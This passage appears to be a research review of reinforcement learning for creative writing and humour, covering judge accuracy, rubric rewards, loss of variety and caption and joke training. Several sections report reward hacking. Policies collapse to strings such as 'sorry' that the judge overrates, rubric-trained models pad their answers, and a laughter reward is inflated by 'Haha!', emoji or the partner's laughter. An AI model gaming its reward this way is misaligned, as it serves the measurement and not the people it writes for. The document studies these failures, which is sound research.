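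The 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with screenwriters' labels on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size as the judge scored 54.1%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on a test this small.

The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on fiction. The judge compares two stories, but GRPO needs a reward for each one, so the trainer picked one story from each group at random as a reference. Every other story got +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. A middling story can get either reward depending on the reference, but its average reward reflects how many of the other stories it beats.

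Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

| Opponent of the trained policy | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Same model with standard GRPO and the Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

If ties count as half a win and the results follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy trained on the reward model with 54.1% accuracy would beat the untrained one about 56% of the time. As expected, training on a nearly random reward seems to have improved the policy only slightly.

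Li and colleagues also ran a version of their method that changed only the reward model. The policy trained with the 68.3% accurate reward model won 62.7% of comparisons with the policy trained with the 54.1% accurate one. This result suggests that a more accurate reward can lead to stories people prefer, and it is more direct evidence than anything in the study by Raychev and colleagues. But it comes from only two reward models, and they differ in more than accuracy. One writes an analysis and gives a verdict, while the other produces a score.

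The trainer also increased the penalty for stories that the policy wrote with confidence but the judge rejected, and halved the reward for confident stories that it accepted. The policy trained with these weights beat one trained without them in 58.9% of comparisons. A 14-point gain in the reward model's accuracy therefore helped only slightly more than this change in weighting.

The two studies' findings on reasoning don't necessarily conflict. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that had all learned their labels fairly well, whereas the judge without reasoning in the Alibaba study had learned almost nothing useful.

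### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks quality down into a list of criteria, and a language model checks a story against them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends criteria that draw on expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality and are weighted by importance. An evaluator should be able to check each one on its own. In *Writer-R1* (2026), which applies the idea to open-ended writing, a model produces a rubric for each request, and a judge then gives every item a whole-number score and comments. The judge is told to act as "a rigorous academic reviewer", a role that might suit an essay better than a comic story.

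The best-known model trained with rubrics for creative writing is Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judged its own outputs by writing several responses to a prompt and comparing them in pairs, using three kinds of rubric. The core rubrics describe a good assistant. They reward clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone, but not originality or surprise. Another set forbids opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good, since both are tricks for pleasing a judge. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

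Moonshot used tasks with checkable answers to keep updating the judge during training, on the theory that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to subjective ones. There is some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI's o3 is strong at mathematics but did badly on WritingPreferenceBench.

The finished Kimi K2 model was particularly strong in creative writing. It had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second among the models tested, with 72.8%. On the benchmark's hard general prompts, Kimi K2 scored 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4. It also ranked fifth on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in July 2025 after more than 3,000 user votes, but those votes covered all kinds of request. None of these results isolates the effect of the rubrics from that of the model's size, data or other training.

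The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that its rubrics may favour responses that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous, because they discourage disclaimers and hedging. In fiction, the same preference could count against an unreliable narrator or an uncertain ending.

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad writing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this outside creative writing, on tasks that included medical questions. Strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared responses without one (figures from *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026).

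The rubric's design explains the reversal. About 90% of its weight went to criteria that a response could meet by including something, such as a particular medical fact. The trained model learned to include more, so its answers became more complete but much less concise and slightly less accurate. A story rubric that asks for sensory detail, a twist and a distinctive voice would have the same weakness, because a policy could meet every criterion by adding material. Checking the criteria more accurately would only reward these additions more reliably.

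### Loss of variety

The shared opening line in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues is an extreme case of a common problem, the loss of variety. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reviews earlier findings that RLHF makes outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning does, and that models without such training do better on tasks that call for unpredictable output. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this loss, because each test pair contains only two stories and the label records only which one is better.

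Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, measured both quality and variety. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 421,000 stories from Reddit's writing-prompts forum, using votes as the measure of quality. Their methods included DPO and ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. Their pilot runs with PPO failed, and they note that subjective evaluation makes a robust reward model hard to build.

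To score the results, they trained a separate reward model to predict votes. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual votes on held-out stories, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 68% under the normal-distribution formula from the section on theory. The accuracy estimate may be too high, because the correlation covers stories from different prompts and some prompts attract more votes than others.

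DPO and ORPO both raised predicted votes compared with supervised fine-tuning, while variety stayed the same or fell. DPO usually raised predicted votes more than ORPO but often reduced variety more. Commercial models such as GPT-4o scored high on quality and low on variety. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," two of four GPT-4o stories were about a newly crowned king who doubts himself while his beloved reassures him. A third set the same situation in an office, with a newly promoted manager and his wife.

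Chung and colleagues then changed the loss so that unusual good stories counted for more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}}=\delta(y^+)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)$$

Here $\delta(y^+)$ is the average distance between the preferred story and the other stories for the same prompt, in meaning, style or both. After rescaling, the weights for a prompt average 1 and the most typical story has a weight of 0. For the king prompt, the resulting Llama model wrote about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage and a child who discovers that the family hunts marine spirits.

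Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They found the best story in the new model's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's set 24% of the time, and always judged the new model's set more varied. Against ordinary DPO, the new model led on variety by 62% to 26%. Its lead on quality, 50% to 34%, could be due to chance. The judges weren't independent and couldn't assess the prose from summaries, but the result suggests that preference training can preserve variety without an obvious loss of quality. The method needs several stories per prompt. When it had at most four, predicted votes fell, probably because too many good stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but reduced variety somewhat.

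Diversity measures based on meaning and wording may miss other kinds of repetition. Stories about bears, managers and divers, for example, can all follow the same emotional pattern. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that both became more uniform even under training methods designed to preserve variety.

Other groups have tried to build variety into the reward or the data. One method tested in *Creative Priming* (2026) calculates the reward by multiplying a quality score by a measure of how much the story differs from others in its group, so a well-written story that closely resembles the others gets a low reward. *Creative Preference Optimization* instead trained models on over 200,000 human responses and ratings from psychological tests of creativity, and reports that they outperformed GPT-4o in both automated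 and human evaluations.

Models may also be able to regain variety that earlier training removed. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) taught a model to switch, for parts of a story, to a freer style closer to that of a model before preference training. Annotators found its stories more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained model in 70.3% of cases. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) further trains the original base model on creative writing, then restores an adjustable share of the ability to follow instructions before reinforcement learning.

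### Training on a word game

Researchers can avoid judging taste by training on a task that has right answers and seems to need creativity. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde et al., 2026) uses Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single-word clue and the others guess which words on the board it refers to. A good clue connects several target words without suggesting any of the others. "Platform", for example, could link a chair, an altar and a stage.

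The policy learned both to give clues and to guess. If $T$ is the set of target words, $N$ the other words on the board and $G$ the guesses, the reward is

$$\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}-\frac{|N\cap G|}{|N|}-\frac{|G\setminus(T\cup N)|}{|G|}$$

With four targets and three other words, a clue that leads to three correct guesses and one wrong word from the board earns a reward of 3/4 − 1/3, or about 0.42. When the policy gave the clue, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed. The scoring is exact, but it depends on Gemini's word associations, so an ingenious clue gets a low reward if a person would guess the targets from it but Gemini would not.

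Deshpande and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,680 examples, then tested them on tasks that included writing stories and understanding jokes. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. Its creativity score for five-sentence stories rose from 2.67 to 2.86, and for 1,000-word stories from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge. Its accuracy at matching captions to *New Yorker* cartoons rose from 57.1% to 59.6%. But on one set of 30 competition mathematics problems, it solved 20, down from 24.

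The smaller models mostly improved at mathematics and science but lost variety, so rewarding checkable answers does not prevent such a loss. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was asked repeatedly for lists of unrelated words, its share of unique words fell from 20% before training to 10% afterwards. Its short stories also became slightly less creative, while the creativity of the 4-billion-parameter model's stories did not change. The largest model's share of unique words rose from 26% to 28%.

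It is also unclear how much the game itself contributed. Deshpande and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a game or puzzle that doesn't depend on word associations, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general, or practice at reasoning before answering, may account for part of the gains.

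## Humour training with rewards learned from human ratings

A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used a reward model similar to the weaker one in the joke-writing example, which had 65% accuracy. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, trained a judge on readers' ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions, used it to train a language model, and then asked people to rank the captions. The judge picked the higher-rated caption in 64.7% of held-out pairs, and people found the trained model no funnier than it had been before reinforcement learning. Because the training hardly changed the model, this result is not clear evidence against using a judge with 65% accuracy.

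### A caption judge with 65% accuracy

The judge is a version of BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, so it sees both the cartoon and the caption. Lange trained it with a Bradley–Terry loss on about 14,000 pairs of captions for 140 cartoons. To remove near-ties, Lange used only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The judge's accuracy was 69.1% on the training cartoons and 64.7% (95% interval 63.1% to 66.2%) on 47 new ones.

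GRPO needs the judge to rank several captions for the same cartoon, including some of similar quality, and the judge was much worse at that. Its rankings within a cartoon had an average Kendall correlation of 0.129 with the readers' ratings, so it put only about 56% of pairs in the right order. Noisy ratings of captions with few votes explain part of the drop.

The judge's Kendall correlation with the ratings also fell as the captions got funnier, and the judge rarely gave outstanding captions outstanding scores. This is a serious weakness for training, because a policy that already writes passable captions can improve only if the judge distinguishes passable captions from very funny ones.

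Lange examined the ten largest disagreements between the judge and the readers, one from each cartoon. In five of them, the judge preferred an all-purpose line to a joke that depended on the drawing. For example, one cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back. Readers preferred "Pachydermatologists", which makes sense only as a joke that treats the hunters as a skin complaint, while the judge preferred "I prefer it to the spray." The judge also gave low scores to dialect spelling, deliberate typos and captions of unusual length.

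Some contest entries still included their authors' names, marked with an @ sign. When Lange removed the tags from 642 such captions, the judge's scores for them rose by an average of 0.38, or about 0.7 standard deviations. He takes this as a sign that the judge had learned something unrelated to humour. But readers may have disliked signed captions, in which case the penalty made the judge more accurate. Either way, the penalty would matter little in training unless the policy often signed its captions.

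### Seven versions of one policy

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that received a written description of each cartoon instead of the picture. Lange first fine-tuned it on about 70,000 captions rated in the top 10%. He then trained six more versions from this fine-tuned model, using the judge's score, a second reward called CoVO, or both.

CoVO, short for "context-based score for value and originality", comes from earlier research on creative text. If $x$ is the description of the cartoon and $y$ the caption, the score is

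$$\lambda_v \log p(x|y) \;-\; \lambda_o \log p(y|x)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the SFT model assigns and the two $\lambda$ are weights. The first term, "value", is high if the model could guess the cartoon from the caption. The second, "originality", is high if the model would not have expected the caption. Many theories of humour hold that a joke sets up an incongruity and then resolves it, and Lange hoped that a surprising but relevant caption would do both.

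Each version wrote 100 captions per test cartoon at each of two sampling temperatures. The judge compared them with 30 human captions for the same cartoon.

| Version | Reward after SFT | Wins against human captions, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 60.1% |
| GRPO | Judge only | 60.4% |
| GRPO | Judge and CoVO | 60.5% |
| GRPO | CoVO | 60.4% |
| GRPO | Value only | 60.2% |
| GRPO | Originality only | 60.3% |
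| DPO | Pairs ranked by judge and CoVO | 60.5% |

Training directly on the judge's score raised the win rate by only about 0.3 points. The versions had such similar win rates because they mostly wrote the same captions. Between any two versions Lange compared, 68% to 75% of the captions were identical.

He also read and classified all 1,400 captions the seven versions wrote for two of the cartoons at the lower temperature. He found no joke in 36% of them, and only 24% made real use of the scene. For a drawing of a caveman painting a mammoth that poses for him, one of the better captions was "What part of 'draw me large' did you not understand?" Many others just mentioned an elephant in the room. These classifications reflect one person's sense of humour, but they suggest the policy had plenty of room to improve.

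### Why training changed so little

Lange first checked that GRPO worked. In a test run, a caption received a reward of 1 if it reached a minimum length and 0 otherwise. This reward rose by 26% over 500 steps, and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose from 0.11 to 0.32. With the humour reward, the divergence rose only from 0.015 to 0.053 and the score stayed flat. He concluded that the optimiser worked and that the humour reward gave it nothing useful to learn.

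The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't quite follow. A length rule favours the same change for every cartoon, so even tiny updates add up. What makes a caption funny differs between cartoons, so updates from a humour reward partly cancel out. A useful humour reward could therefore also look flat if the training steps are small.

The KL penalty did not limit how much the policy changed during training. Lange reduced its coefficient from 0.04 to 0.01, 0.005 and finally zero, and the trainable weights changed by 0.17% to 0.20% each time. Sampling 32 captions per cartoon instead of 8 should give a cleaner estimate of which captions the judge prefers, but it only raised the change from 0.173% to 0.178%.

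Raising the learning rate to 10, 100 and 1,000 times Lange's original $5\times10^{-7}$ did change the policy. In one run, the judge's average score rose from 0.846 to 1.093, but the policies trained at higher rates had mostly collapsed. Each collapsed policy wrote the same string for all 44 validation cartoons, for which the original policy had written 44 different captions. One of these strings was "sorry", another repeated the word "myth", and a third was only spaces. The judge scored such strings higher than normal captions.

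The accuracy test could not have revealed this flaw, because it used only captions people had entered in the contest. Lange tried to fix the judge by adding empty and repetitive captions, each with a funniness score of zero, to its training data. He decided in advance to continue only if human captions outscored the artificial ones in at least 80% of validation cases. Neither of the two data mixtures he tried met that standard, and the judge's accuracy on human captions fell by 19 points.

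Other training algorithms did no better. PPO raised the judge's score by about 2% early in the run, but the gain had disappeared by step 350. One round of DPO improved the combined score slightly, almost entirely through CoVO, but further rounds undid the gain. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) also found no benefit from DPO over SFT in a 7-billion-parameter joke-writing model, although the preferences came from a language model.

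Lange blames the reward for the failure. The collapse does show that this judge is unsafe to optimise hard, but he tested little between very weak and excessive optimisation. Policies trained on CoVO collapsed at 10 times the original learning rate, while those trained only on the judge's score collapsed at 100 times. The judge-only run at 10 times the original rate might therefore have changed the captions without ruining them, but the thesis does not describe its captions and no readers evaluated them. Lange also reports no run that combined a higher learning rate with a stronger KL penalty, the usual defence against this kind of collapse.

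### What readers preferred

In the human study, 46 people each ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, which produced 920 rankings. One caption came from the SFT model, one from the GRPO version trained on the judge and CoVO together, and one from the top 10% of human entries. The human caption came first in 66.4% of rankings, the SFT caption in 18.9% and the GRPO caption in 14.7%. People preferred the human caption to the SFT caption 74.9% of the time and to the GRPO caption 78.9% of the time.

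The judge had preferred the models' captions to human ones about 60% of the time, which seems to be the reverse of the readers' ranking, but the human captions in the two comparisons differed in quality. Lange took the judge's 30 captions per cartoon from the test set, apparently without selecting the best, while the readers saw only highly rated ones. A model trained on good captions might really beat an average contest entry. To measure the disagreement properly, the judge would have to score the same 60 captions that people ranked, and the thesis doesn't report those scores.

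The two audiences also differed. The judge learned from ratings by visitors to the *New Yorker* rating site, whereas 85% of the study's participants were under 30 and most lived in Western or Northern Europe. Asked whether they had found at least one funny caption for every cartoon, only 16 of the 42 participants who answered said they had, even though each set included a highly rated human caption.

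In the comparison that best tests the training, people preferred the SFT model's caption to the GRPO model's 51.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But the judge's average scores for the two models differed by only 0.001, while the standard deviation between captions was 0.2. Readers could not have noticed an improvement that small, even if the judge were perfect. The 920 rankings also cover only 20 pairs of SFT and GRPO captions, so one unusually good or bad caption could shift the result by a few percentage points.

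The study therefore cannot show whether captions get funnier when a policy gains substantial reward from a judge with 65% accuracy. Lange suggests that the scores stayed flat because SFT on highly rated captions had left GRPO little room to improve the model. That may be true of the judge's score, but readers still saw room for improvement, since they preferred the human caption about three times out of four. Lange limits his conclusions to this system and says that other rewards might work better.

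### Editing headlines

Lange had started with a smaller task, in which the policy makes a news headline funny by replacing one word. The data came from Humicroedit, a set of edited headlines that people rated from 0 to 3, and a similar dataset. Few headlines had more than one edit, which left only about 4,000 pairs for training the judge. The judge clearly overfit, getting 97.3% of its training pairs right but only 56.8% of the validation pairs. The best system in a 2020 competition on the same dataset reached 67.4%, so disagreement between readers doesn't fully explain the low score.

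In its largest errors, the judge tended to give high scores to words that were merely out of place. When an edit changed "Florida politics" to "tree politics" in a headline about migration from Puerto Rico, the judge predicted a rating of 2.94, while people gave it 0.4. In another headline, Donald Trump presses a red button and a butler brings him a Coke, which the edit changed to a comb. People rated this 2.6, presumably because of the many jokes about Trump's hair, but the judge predicted 0.23. Lange concludes that the judge detected incongruity but not whether the new word made sense of it.

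GRPO changed this policy about as little as it had changed the caption writer. The version trained on the judge's score used the same replacement word as the SFT model for 78% of headlines, and the version trained on CoVO did so for 66%. The first version's average humour score rose only from 1.20 to 1.23. CoVO, which was supposed to encourage originality, made the replacement words more repetitive, because the policy could reuse a few words to which the reference model assigned a low probability in almost any headline.

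All the versions had learned the joke about Trump's hair from the training data, but they often used it where it made no sense. In a headline about German police averting a terrorist attack, every version replaced "attack" with "toupee", and the judge gave the result a high score. The SFT model had made the same substitution, so reinforcement learning didn't cause the problem, but training with a judge that rewards such jokes can't correct it. No readers compared the trained models' headlines.

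### Earlier training on the caption ratings

Zhang and colleagues, who released the caption ratings in 2024, had already used them to train Mistral 7B, a small open language model. They trained their reward model on 1,000 pairs of captions from each of roughly 270 contests, about 19 times as many pairs as were used for Lange's judge. It was 74% accurate, close to the stronger reward model in the joke-writing example. But the captions in each pair had to differ in rating by twice as much, relative to the uncertainty in the ratings, so the pairs were easier to judge.

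The researchers compared several ways of using the ratings. For best-of-N, the reward model chose the top 10 captions out of 50. PPO used the same reward model, and DPO used pairs of human captions. For each of 91 held-out cartoons, GPT-4 Turbo compared ten captions from the model with ten human ones. GPT-4o also compared the two groups, judging each only by its funniest caption.

| Method | Wins against median human captions | Wins against median, funniest caption only | Wins against top ten human captions |
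|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.8% | 12.6% | 5.0% |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| SFT | 14.3% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| PPO | 24.7% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% | 9.3% |

With 91 cartoons, win rates of around 30% have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. DPO made the clearest gain, in the comparison of the funniest captions. It doesn't use a separate reward model, so it avoids the problem of scoring unfamiliar captions during training. SFT seems to have made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the model learned from the top 1,000 captions in each contest, most of which are not very funny. Lange's SFT data included about 500 captions per cartoon and may have had a similar effect, but his readers saw no captions from the untrained model for comparison.

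The PPO run is a textbook case of overoptimisation. The table shows its progress every ten iterations, each with a batch size of 128.

| Iteration | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.259 |
| Wins against median human captions | 17.0% | 24.7% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The reward rose more than fortyfold, while the win rate increased briefly and then fell far below its starting point. The reward model was 74% accurate on human captions, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that PPO soon produced captions unlike those the model had learned from, which made its scores unreliable. They add that changing a single word can ruin a joke, so a small departure from familiar captions may be enough to cause this.

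The people in the study judged captions by Claude 3 Opus, but not those by the fine-tuned models. GPT-4 Turbo probably compares groups of captions well enough to detect a fall from 25% to 5%, but it is less reliable for small differences between methods.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *From Perception to Punchline*, where training produced better memes overall. They train a reward model on pairs of memes that use the same template image. The reward model estimates how many other candidates each caption would beat, and training raises the probability of the captions with the most expected wins, with a KL penalty.

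The improvement Li and colleagues report can't be credited to a reward learned from human ratings alone. Their method first teaches the model to consider several interpretations of an image before writing a caption, and some of their preference labels may be generated automatically. They argue that people can compare humour reliably only within a template, but that can't explain why their training succeeded and Lange's did not, because Lange's judge also compared only captions for the same cartoon.

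### Choosing among jokes without training

A weak judge can also choose among finished jokes, without further training the model that wrote them. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) used this approach in a competition for joke-writing systems. Each joke had to fit a news headline or include certain words, and people voted on pairs of jokes from different systems. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

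For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produced 50 candidate jokes by listing associations and then combining them. The system removed jokes that broke the rules or closely resembled others. A preference model then compared the remaining jokes in pairs and ranked them.

To build the preference model, Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a language model to describe how the two jokes in each training pair differed. They grouped thousands of these descriptions into 17 features, such as a clear punchline, economy of words and dark humour. A language model assessed which joke in a pair had more of each feature. They then fitted a simple regression to human choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

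The preference model was 83% accurate on pairs of Reddit jokes, 64% on jokes rated by paid assessors and 77% on votes from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare jokes by language models. Versions that scored each joke separately reached only 63%, 58% and 45% respectively. For the competition, the team relied on the model trained on Humor Arena votes, but its accuracy fell to 61% on each of the other two datasets, which came from different audiences. The competition's voters were also a new audience, so its accuracy there may have been nearer 61% than 77%.

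A judge with 61% accuracy can still be useful for selection. If its errors were independent of quality, the random-error model from the theory section predicts that its pick from 50 candidates would be about 0.76 standard deviations above average, or better than roughly 78% of the candidates. With 65% accuracy, its pick would be about one standard deviation above average.

The competition can't confirm this estimate or show how much the judge contributed, because Tikhonov and Ivanov did not enter a version of their system that picked candidates at random. The system won with a mediocre judge, but it also used some of the strongest language models then available, which might have done well with any reasonable choice of candidates.

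There is a good theoretical reason to expect selection to be safer than training. If the generator writes a worthless but overrated output once in 100,000 attempts, as in the first section's example, that output has only a 0.05% chance of appearing among 50 candidates. Training can make it common, much as "sorry" became common in the outputs of Lange's policies.

The best direct evidence on best-of-N and PPO comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the same reward model for both. They emphasise that best-of-N won 35.7% of comparisons with median human captions, against 24.7% for PPO. However, the two methods used different prompts and started from different win rates. Best-of-N gained 9.9 points from a starting rate of 25.8%, while PPO, with a simpler prompt, gained 7.7 points from 17.0% by iteration 10. The gains were therefore similar when PPO was stopped at its best point, although the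 team chose that point with the same GPT-based comparisons that it used for the results, which biases them in PPO's favour. The main advantage of best-of-N was that it didn't require finding a stopping point, whereas 40 more iterations of PPO produced a much worse policy than the one it started from.

Selection can still favour outputs that match common biases. If a judge prefers long jokes, it will find some among any 50 candidates, and Dogra and colleagues found that choosing from only five increased stereotypes. Selection can also reduce variety. In the caption experiments, a measure of how much the ten captions differed in meaning fell from 0.53 to 0.49 with best-of-N but rose to 0.60 with PPO and 0.71 with DPO. Selection also needs new candidates for each request and can't produce a joke that the generator never writes. That second limit is probably part of why strong generators appealed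 to competitors, since their 50 attempts are more likely to include something funny.

Lange could have tested selection with very little extra work, because his judge had already scored 100 captions per cartoon from the SFT model. Readers could have compared the top-scoring caption with a randomly chosen one, which would have tested the judge without the difficulties of reinforcement learning. In the random-error model, a Kendall correlation of 0.129 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20 between score and rating. If that held for the model's own captions, the top-scoring caption out of 100 would be about half a standard deviation funnier than average.

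## Humour training with language models as judges

A team without human ratings can use an existing language model to rate how funny its policy's jokes are. This is cheap and works for any topic, but the team usually can't measure the judge's accuracy because it has no human labels to compare with the scores. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such training. It covers attempts to exploit the reward and three training runs whose success targets were set in advance.

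### A simulated audience

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, chats with a larger Qwen model while they work together on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. The larger model follows a script that has it tease, joke, complain, swear or point out something odd on about half of its turns. This gives the policy chances to be funny, but its only instructions are to reply naturally in one or two sentences.

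A third model, GLM-4.5-Air, is the audience. It continues the conversation as the other participant, and the humour reward depends on the probability that its next message would begin with laughter. Larson measures the logarithm of this probability in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Adding one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. If $L$ is the log-probability of laughter after one of the policy's replies, the "taste" score of that reply is

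$$\max\!\Big(0,\;1+\frac{L}{18.4}\Big)$$

and the taste score $T$ of a conversation is the average over the policy's replies. A reply scores 1 if laughter is certain and 0 if its probability is below about one in 100 million. In one evaluation, the average log-probability was about −14.3, which corresponds to less than one in a million. The reward therefore mostly compares degrees of very improbable laughter. It also measures what GLM expects someone to type in an office chat, where a good dry remark may get a dry reply instead of a "haha".

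The training reward adds credit for staying on topic and for not repeating earlier replies, and subtracts some for formatting faults.

### Three ways to fool the reward

Adding "Haha!" to the policy's reply raised the log-probability of laughter by 6.36 nats on average over 500 conversations. That makes laughter about 580 times as likely and adds roughly 0.35 to the reply's taste score. A laughing emoji added 5.75 nats. Larson then deleted laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model reads. This almost eliminated the effect of eight common forms, including "lol" and "hahaha". But the filter did not remove three other emoji or the emoticon "xD", which still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats.

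The first version of the filter removed laughter only from the policy's messages, so the partner's laughter still affected the score. Leaving it in raised the policy's taste score by 0.10 on turns after the partner had laughed, while on other turns the filter made no clear difference. In the training data, the partner's laughter was the strongest measured predictor of which conversations in a GRPO group got higher taste scores. Measured features of the policy's own replies explained only 1.2% of the variation. GRPO would therefore have rewarded the policy partly for having a cheerful partner. The final filter removes laughter from both speakers' messages.

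The third weakness was in a different reward, meant to measure surprise. A model predicted an ordinary reply and then a reply with a twist. To pass, the policy's reply had to differ in meaning from the ordinary one and be closer to the one with the twist. When Larson shuffled the words of real replies, 13 of 50 shuffled replies passed, compared with 12 of 50 witty ones. Adding a test of the wording's probability caught the shuffled text, but the combined test also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so it was never used in training.

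A fourth candidate, a scorer that Larson trained on people's ratings of *New Yorker* captions, could rank captions from contests it had not seen. But on office conversations, its rankings correlated negatively with the audience model's. One author reviewed a small set of pairs and preferred the audience model's choices more often than the caption scorer's, although many of the pairs contained nothing funny. This suggests that a scorer's accuracy on captions may be a poor guide to its accuracy in conversation, but one author's taste can't establish which scorer was better.

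### Three training runs

Larson trained the policy with GRPO for 200 steps in each of three runs, C, D and E, with each run continuing from the one before. The evaluation combines the parts of the reward differently from training:

$$C=F\,(1-S)\,(1+0.5\,T)\,B$$

Here $F$ is the share of replies that stay on topic, and $S$ is the highest level of self-repetition. $B$ is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. The table shows gains over the original model, with the preregistered targets in brackets.

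| Run | Main change | Gain in combined score | Gain in taste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | First run, 30% of the weight on taste | 0.059 (0.03) | About 0 (no target) |
| D | 60% of the weight on taste | 0.026 (0.03) | 0.0032 (0.015) |
| E | More trainable weights, laughter filter for both speakers | 0.090 (0.02) | 0.0092 (0.015) |
| E, second evaluation | Same model, new conversations | 0.095 | 0.0148 |
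| E, third evaluation | Same model, new conversations | 0.109 | 0.0086 |

Run E's combined score rose by 0.090, easily meeting its target, but hardly any of the gain came from humour. Taste rose by 0.0092, which contributed only about 0.003. The policy had mainly learned to avoid faults. The number of conversations scoring zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

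The taste score rose in all three evaluations of run E, by 0.011 on average, which is unlikely to be chance. In the first evaluation, the gain was 0.0092, or about 0.17 nats, which means laughter became 18% more likely from a tiny starting probability. Before the filter, a single "Haha!" would have raised a reply's score more than 30 times as much.

Noise in the audience model may have made humour harder to learn. With 200 requests running at once, scores for the same conversation typically differed by 1.4 to 1.7 nats between calls, though training used only 24 simultaneous requests. GRPO divides by the spread within each group, so it probably amplified some noise. The leak from the partner's laughter also affected runs C and D. When Larson rescored run D's conversations with the corrected filter, the run's taste gain fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001.

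The policy did not learn the exploits that were still available to it. It still used the four unfiltered symbols very rarely, and its wording stayed about as varied as before, unlike the Chalmers policies that collapsed to single strings. No human panel rated the trained model's replies, so even a much larger rise in taste would not have shown that the model had become funnier.

### Jokes ranked by a language model

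In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra had a language model rank a fixed collection of jokes before training began. Kimi K2 and Qwen2.5-32B wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, mostly news headlines and word pairs. They used six comic personas, including a cynic, an absurdist and a neurotic. Llama 3.3 70B then compared every pair of jokes for each prompt, and these comparisons determined each joke's Elo rating.

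Ajayi and Mitra first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ten highest-rated jokes per prompt, then tried two further methods. DPO used pairs of one top-five joke and one bottom-five joke. "O-GRPO" is supervised fine-tuning on all 24 jokes, with each joke weighted in proportion to $e^{A_i}$, where $A_i$ is its GRPO-style advantage within the group. Despite its name, O-GRPO does not sample new outputs from the policy.

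Llama 3.3 70B and a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the results with jokes by other models on 400 new prompts. The table shows the Elo-style ratings.

| Version of the 7B model | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 643 | 703 |
| SFT | 1,128 | 1,132 |
| SFT, then DPO | 1,124 | 1,138 |
| SFT, then O-GRPO | 1,071 | 1,080 |

SFT made a large difference under both judges, but DPO added nothing measurable and O-GRPO made the model worse. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that preference training adds little once the SFT data is good. The training records suggest a narrower explanation for the DPO result. A policy identical to its reference model has a DPO loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss fell to 0.51 on the training pairs, but its lowest value on held-out pairs was 0.74, which is worse than with no training. If this is the standard DPO loss, the policy fitted its training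 pairs without learning a preference that carried over to new ones.

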